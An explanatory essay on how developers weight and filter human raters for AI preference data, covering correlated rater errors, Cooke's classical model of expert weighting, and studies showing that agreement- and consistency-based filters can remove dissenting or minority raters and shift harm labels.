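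Shared errors can do far more harm. Suppose Lena works with six raters who are each right 60% of the time. Their weights add up to 2.43, so they outvote her if all six agree. This is sensible if their errors are independent, because when all six agree against her, they are right about 56% of the time. But if the six learned the subject from the same bad source and always give the same verdict, they carry no more information than one person. The vote still always follows them, so it is right only 60% of the time. An accurate test score for each rater would not prevent this. The developer has to compare which items the raters missed, and treat people who miss the same ones as closer to a single voter.

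### Cooke's classical model

People who advise governments on volcanoes or disease outbreaks have long faced a similar problem. They need estimates of quantities that nobody can measure yet, and experts disagree. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the "classical model" to weight experts by their performance on questions with known answers. It works like this:

1. An analyst chooses about ten calibration questions from the experts' field. The experts don't know the true values, but the analyst does or soon will.
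2. For each quantity, every expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value half the time, and above the high value 5% of the time.
3. The analyst scores each expert on statistical accuracy (also called calibration) and on information.
4. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff.

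Statistical accuracy measures whether the true values fall where the expert said they would. The three values create four intervals, which should contain shares $p=(0.05,0.45,0.45,0.05)$ of the truths. If they actually contain shares $s_i$ of the $N$ truths, the score is

$$C=P\Big(\chi^2_3\ge 2N\sum_i s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\Big),$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the chance that an expert whose ranges were sound would miss by at least this much through bad luck. Here are two invented experts with ten questions each:

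| | Truths in the four intervals | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| Quinn | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 |

Information measures how narrow an expert's ranges are. Without it, an expert could score well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Quinn's ranges are much narrower than Petra's, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, so Petra gets over 99% of the weight. Quinn may get none, because experts below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst picks the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the calibration questions.

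Gaps this wide are normal. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) covers 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, with panels of four to 21 experts. The best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, also by Colson and Cooke, reports that fewer than a third of the experts in those studies were statistically accurate.

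A developer can't apply the method directly to raters who only click on the better answer. She could ask them for a percentage chance that each answer is correct, then check how many of the answers they gave 90% were correct.

### Whether performance weights work on new questions

The weighted combination beat a simple average of the experts on the calibration questions in 32 of the 33 studies. That isn't surprising, since the analysts had used those questions to set the weights. A fair test needs new questions, but the quantities the experts were hired to estimate rarely become known.

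Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights on 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, as measured by statistical accuracy multiplied by information. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about one time in 1,000.

Performance weights had the advantage on held-out questions because their forecasts were about twice as informative as those from equal weights, but their statistical accuracy score was only about 75% as high. Colson and Cooke consider that loss small because this score often varies by several orders of magnitude between experts. But someone who mainly wants ranges that contain the truth as often as they should would have no reason to prefer performance weights based on these results.

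The result also depends on what share of the questions the analysts use to set the weights. When they used only 20% to 40%, performance weights did better in 19 or 20 studies, which could easily be chance. Weights based on so few questions are mostly noise. But using 80% of ten questions to set the weights leaves only two for the test.

Other researchers had found weaker results by holding out one question at a time. As Colson and Cooke recount, Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which isn't statistically significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage when they analyzed 28 studies, but not when they later analyzed 40.

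Cooke replies that holding out one question biases the test against performance weights, an argument he also makes in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (2013). For example, suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. If half the tosses are heads, the two experts get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. Holding out one tail leaves one more head than tails, so the first expert gets four times the second's weight. The combined forecast then gives tails only a 32% chance, and it is tested on a toss that landed tails.

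This bias is real, but the example doesn't show how much of Lin and Cheng's result it explains. Colson and Cooke also found that some of Lin and Cheng's figures didn't match those from the standard software.

Clemen also objected to judging the method by the same scores it uses to set the weights, and proposed instead measuring how close the combined middle value comes to the truth. Eggstaff and colleagues later did this for 62 studies, and performance weights came closer in 74% of 75 million predictions. This answers Clemen's objection, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because the predictions reuse the same few hundred questions in different splits.

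Cooke helped to write the comparison of his own model, so a replication by people with no stake in it would be welcome, but the evidence favours weighting experts by tested performance in most cases. Equal weights sometimes do better, as they did at every split in a San Diego study. Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts check each study separately and use equal weights where performance weights fail on held-out questions. A developer can do the same with raters by setting the weights on 32 of the 40 test items, checking the vote on the other eight, and repeating this with many splits.

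### Filters that remove dissent

On contested items, a filter meant to remove bad raters can remove people with unusual values. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, studied two datasets that still included the people the original researchers had identified as spammers. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, had judged whether language was harmful. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers, had given opinions about their working lives.

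Fleisig and colleagues ranked raters by three common reliability measures that all depend on agreement, then removed the lowest-ranked. This often removed honest people who disagreed. On the survey of workers, none of the measures separated spammers from other raters better than keeping everyone did. On the harmful-language data, two of the three helped slightly when used to remove the lowest 2–4%. With all three, removing more than about 5% moved the average label away from that of the honest raters.

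The measures failed partly because they treat unusual answers as random noise. Most of the spammers answered similarly to everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. An honest person with firm but rare opinions can look more suspicious than someone who always clicks "No". *NUTMEG* (2025), which describes a model for separating systematic disagreement from spam, likewise warns that older statistical methods can make good annotators from a minority group look incompetent.

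A known-answer test can do the same if its answer key records the developer's opinion, for example on which of two jokes is more offensive. Raters who disagree with her will then be recorded as incompetent.

### The 18.6% of harm labels that changed

Filtering by consistency has a similar problem. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that many ratings don't express a stable opinion. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one person rated the same response to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

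That result uses a different dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum harm). The researchers told raters to use their own values and deliberately chose many borderline requests.

These raters never saw the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to measure consistency indirectly. They had three language models sort the requests into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five requests, they then calculated

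$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance for random sets of her ratings}}.$$

A value near 1 means a rater's ratings within a theme are as scattered as her ratings in general. Low values were counted as a sign of genuine preferences.

But requests on one theme can differ greatly in harm. Suppose five requests about child safety range from childproofing a cupboard to abusing a child. A rater who scores them 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100 has a high variance, while one who gives all five 95 has none. Telling the requests apart would raise the first rater's score on Weiss and Shanteau's index, but the same spread can lower her score on this measure.

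To see how the measure affects labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each request and called it harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They compared three pools of raters:

| Pool | Requests whose majority label differed from the full pool's |
|---|---|
| More consistent half | 17 |
| Less consistent half | 11 |

The headline figure of 18.6% doesn't match 17 out of 150 requests, which is 11.3%. It may combine both comparisons, whose counts total 28 (18.7%), or Ghafouri and colleagues may have used a smaller set of requests. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the figure combines both comparisons, it overstates the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

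The more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13.2 points more harmful on average, enough to move many borderline requests across the threshold of 50. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the other half as more permissive and less stable.

With no answer key, the change in labels can't show whether the stricter half judged better. They may have read more closely and noticed dangers that the others missed. But a filter that kept the strictest half would also have changed many borderline labels, whether or not those people judged well.

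The filter probably didn't change the demographic mix much, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, sex, politics and similar traits hardly predicted inconsistency. But it left a group that sees more requests as harmful.

They have better evidence of unstable judgment elsewhere in the paper. For three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the differences between a rater's two scores exceeded 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. A filter based on such pairs would be easier to defend than one based on themes, but it would need far more than three pairs. They say that nobody yet knows whether filtering by inconsistency improves a reward model.

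A developer could ask both halves factual questions about the same requests, such as whether the user wants to disable an alarm. If the stricter half answers more of them correctly, that is some evidence that it judged harm better. If both halves do equally well, the filter has mainly selected for strictness.

### A rule for contested items

For contested items, developers should test competence on the facts, and choose whose values count by a separate, stated decision. In practice, this means four things:

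1. Ask about the facts and the values separately, and exclude people only for mistakes about the facts or for lack of care.
2. Before anyone sees the test scores, write down whose values should count, in what proportions, and who decided this.
3. Compare the raters who passed with that decision. If too few come from one group, recruit and test more people from it.
4. Keep every rater's verdict on the value question as well as the majority's. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how research papers report annotation, lists such "soft labels" as one alternative to choosing a single winner.

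No test can fully separate a rater's values from her mistakes, but asking what she noticed in an answer will catch many of the mistakes.

The third step matters because even a purely factual test can change whose values the labels reflect. Suppose 100 native speakers and 100 second-language speakers take a test, and 80 of the native speakers pass but only 40 of the second-language speakers do. Among those who pass, 65% of the native speakers and 30% of the second-language speakers call a joke harmful. If every rater has equal weight, 64 of the 120 who passed, or 53%, call it harmful. If the developer had decided to give the two groups equal weight, the figure would be 47.5%, and the majority label would change.

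She can restore the balance by giving each native speaker a weight of 0.75 and each second-language speaker a weight of 1.5. These weights don't reflect accuracy, so she should record them separately from any log-odds weights. By using them, she also assumes that the second-language speakers who passed have the same values as those who failed. If the test mostly measured fluency, she would do better to translate it and retest the second-language speakers.

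A developer may still have good reason to exclude a rater because of her values. Suppose a rater correctly explains that an answer tells the user how to harass an ex-partner, and prefers it anyway. The developer can decide not to train a model on her preferences, but should record this as a decision about her values rather than her competence, because she understood the answer.
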